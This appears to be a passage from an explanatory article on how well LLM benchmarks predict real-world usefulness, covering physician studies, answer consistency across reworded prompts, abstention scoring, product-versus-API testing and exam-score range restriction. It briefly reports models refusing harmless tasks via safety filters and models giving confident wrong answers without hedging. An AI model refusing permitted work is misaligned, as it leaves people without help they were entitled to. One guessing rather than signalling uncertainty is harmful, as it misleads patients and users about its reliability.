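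This design compares each physician's own answers across rounds, so differences in skill between physicians don't affect the comparison. But each physician saw every case twice on the same day, so a second look could raise accuracy even if the model added nothing. A control group that took the second look without suggestions would measure that effect. The physicians also couldn't consult references between rounds, and in Microsoft's study references alone raised physicians' accuracy by 14 points. Reading a fixed list of suggestions is easier than questioning a chatbot, so the design is better suited to evaluating a hospital tool than a website for patients.

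### Getting it right every time

A clinic also needs a model to answer correctly every time, however patients word the question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests this on tasks most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

They ran every prompt six times zero-shot and calculated two figures, the accuracy on a single try and the chance of getting a whole family right in 16 tries, four for each prompt. The last column below shows what the second figure would be if every try had the same independent chance of success.

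| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 85.8% over all 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points over all 16.

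All the models did much better over 16 tries than they would have if their errors were independent, because their errors cluster on particular prompts. A model that was wrong once will often be wrong again when asked in the same words, so repeating the question is a poor check. Rewording it works better, because among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts.

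Different models tend to fail on the same prompt, which limits the benefit of asking a second model. In one family of four prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three prompts caused few errors.

More reasoning effort mainly improved consistency. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got almost every family right at least once at both low and high effort, but the share it got right all 16 times rose from 35.3% to 67.6%.

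These failure rates don't carry over directly to medicine or law. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model on their panel had failed, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On families without images, the top nine models were right all 16 times in 83% to 97% of cases.

The study also gives a reason to doubt exams written for people as tests of models. Across 19 types of task, models tended to do well on the ones people found hard, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model difficulty. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while models struggled with counting objects. Exam writers pick questions that separate good students from weak ones, so they may leave out tasks that every student can do but a model might fail.

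### Knowing when not to answer

A doctor who isn't sure can say so and refer the patient. Ordinary accuracy scores a model zero whether it declines to answer or answers wrongly, so guessing never lowers its score.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, declining is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs c. A model with a probability p of being right should answer only if

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Plain accuracy doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a model can maximize its score by always answering.

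Penalizing wrong answers can change which model is best. Suppose model A answers every question and is right on 85%, while model B is right on 80%, wrong on 5% and declines the rest. A has the higher accuracy. But if a right answer scores 1, a declined question 0 and a wrong answer −c, A scores 0.85 − 0.15c and B scores 0.80 − 0.05c. B is then better whenever a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good, which is usually the case in medicine.

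Current models rarely decline to answer. Kelly and colleagues found that only 4% of wrong answers avoided giving a definite answer. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second LLM judge put the figures lower, at 26%, 10% and 6%, but in the same order. Neither judge labelled the correct answers, so we can't tell whether models hedge more often when they are wrong, which they would have to do for hedging to be a useful warning.

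Refusing to answer is different from declining when unsure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the harmless tasks because of safety filters, which lowered its 16-try score by 4.4 points. A tester who counts every unanswered question as caution would give the model credit for these refusals.

Exam sets can penalise the right response. A model that points out that the photograph is missing from the MedQA question about a woman's nails gets no mark, while one that guesses has a one-in-four chance of being marked correct.

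### The tested system and the one people use

Most rankings use scores from tests run through a developer interface, which lets programs send prompts directly to a model. The public uses products such as the ChatGPT website, which can add hidden instructions, web search, safety filters and a memory of earlier conversations, so a score from the developer interface is only indirect evidence of how well these products perform.

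In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five leading models on common questions from voters and rated half of the answers inaccurate, according to an article in the Las Vegas Sun. The testers used developer interfaces, which they acknowledged don't always give the same answers as the chatbot websites. They defended the choice by saying that chatbots and other AI services run on the same underlying systems.

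That defence holds for services that other companies build on the interface, which may add no safeguards of their own. It is weaker for a voter who uses the website. Testers could find out whether a given product's interface and website answer differently by asking both the same few hundred questions and comparing the answers in pairs.

The 2024 figure is too old to describe today's models. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported more recently that AI systems have improved on basic facts but are still far from reliable enough to be a voter's main source of information.

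Testing the product itself adds a difficulty, because different users may get different answers. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Tiffany Hsu of the *New York Times* reports on work by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III. The researchers said it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias, but cautioned voters against treating AI as a neutral source. If answers do vary by user, a tester needs to use many accounts with different histories and report the spread of results as well as the average.

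The model behind a product name can also change. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly and colleagues ran their final tests, so they excluded Gemini 3.5 Flash. A tester who missed such a change would report the new model's score under the old model's name.

### How well do exam scores predict realistic results?

Realistic tests have flaws of their own, mostly in grading. Microsoft's diagnosis test relies on language models to reveal the findings, judge the diagnosis and help estimate the costs. Nori and colleagues had physicians check the first two uses. The physicians reviewed 508 replies from the model that reveals findings and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate. They also graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judging model on five, and thought it was too strict in four of those cases.

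Broader medical suites have problems too. HealthBench depends on an LLM judge, and outsiders can't rerun most of MedHELM. A public exam with a corrected answer key avoids both problems and costs far less to run.

A quick exam can therefore still be useful for screening out weak models. In Kelly and colleagues' results, ranking the 18 models by a single try gives almost the same order as ranking them by all 16 tries, although a single try badly understates the gaps between models. Of the 153 pairs, only two swap places, both between neighbours in the ranking, and one more pair ties on a single try. Both scores come from the same prompts, though, so this is weaker evidence than agreement between an exam and a separate, realistic task.

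Prediction gets much harder among the leading models, because they differ so little on the exam. School and personnel testers have a formula for this. If the correlation between exam and outcome is r across all candidates, and the shortlisted candidates' exam scores vary only u times as much as everyone's, then the correlation within the shortlist is about

r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If exam scores have a correlation of 0.8 with usefulness across all models, the correlation falls to 0.32 within a shortlist whose scores vary a quarter as much. An exam could therefore be very good at rejecting the weakest 40 of 60 models but nearly useless for choosing among the top five.

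Nobody has yet measured r well for medicine. That would require exam scores for many models and the same realistic outcome measured for each, but the available comparisons cover only one or two models. GPT-4o scored 86.5% on the ophthalmology exam questions but solved 49.3% of Microsoft's step-by-step cases, a drop that reflects both harder cases and a harder format. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model, given patients' medical profiles and histories, reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians. This is evidence that at least one strong model can do useful diagnostic work, but it doesn't show that the model with the best exam score would do it best.

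Microsoft plans a study of MAI-DxO with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. The company has not given a start date, according to EconoTimes.
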